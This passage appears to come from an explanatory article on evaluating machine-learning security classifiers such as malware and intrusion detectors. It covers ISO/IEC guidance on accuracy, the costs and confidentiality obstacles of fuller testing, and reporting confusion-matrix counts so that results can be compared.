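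The most direct official advice on accuracy comes from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Their technical specification *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022) warns that "merely reporting performance in terms of accuracy can be inappropriate", for example when the training data are very unbalanced. It also has sections on ground truth, information leakage, suitable baselines, significance tests and reporting. Following it is voluntary, though a customer could require it in a contract. A full international standard, *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, reached the draft stage in May 2026 and will replace the specification.

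### Objections to fuller reporting

Cost is the most obvious objection. In the example, analysts examine about 3,500 files for the label audit, the live trial and the checks of unflagged files. At $20 each, that costs $70,000, not counting pay for the testers who alter and plant malware. But the detector's false alarms would cost about $390,000 a year, so the company has good reason to test it before buying. A small research group may not be able to afford a live trial. NIST accepts that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective but considers them useful when time, expertise or money is short. Doing the cheapest steps first also helps, since a tool that fails the alarm calculation needs no further testing at that threshold.

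**Confidentiality** is a more serious obstacle for published research. Le cites an early study which found that security is an unusually sensitive subject to research in companies, and whose main result was that its attempt to collect data failed. Employees' files are private, and details such as the exempted publisher would help an attacker. A company can publish counts and rates without the files, but outsiders then can't check its labels. NIST is developing a program in which organizations submit private datasets and developers submit models. The program measures all the models on the same data with the same metrics, and the developers never see the data.

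Readers can't compare results if every team chooses its own threshold, base rate and attacker, but papers that report accuracy are often not comparable either. Le found one intrusion detection study in which a random forest, at 99.9% accuracy, beat two types of neural network at 98%, while other careful studies ranked neural networks first. He thinks the rankings most likely differ because the studies tested the algorithms differently.

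Researchers can make results easier to compare by publishing the four counts of the confusion matrix for each test period, along with recall at one or two standard false positive rates. Readers can then calculate precision for their own base rate. If researchers also release each test case's score and label, readers can try different thresholds.

These counts also let readers calculate **accuracy**, which is the right measure for some tasks. If a missed attack and a false alarm both cost C, the average cost per case is

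C × (1 − accuracy)

provided that the test has the same base rate as real use. The tool with the highest accuracy is then the cheapest. This might hold for a program that sorts known malware into families to decide which specialist should examine it, if every wrong choice wastes about the same amount of time. Accuracy is easiest to interpret when the classes are also about equally common. For other tasks, a researcher can still report accuracy so that readers can compare the result with older papers, but should put beside it the score of a model that always predicts the most common class.
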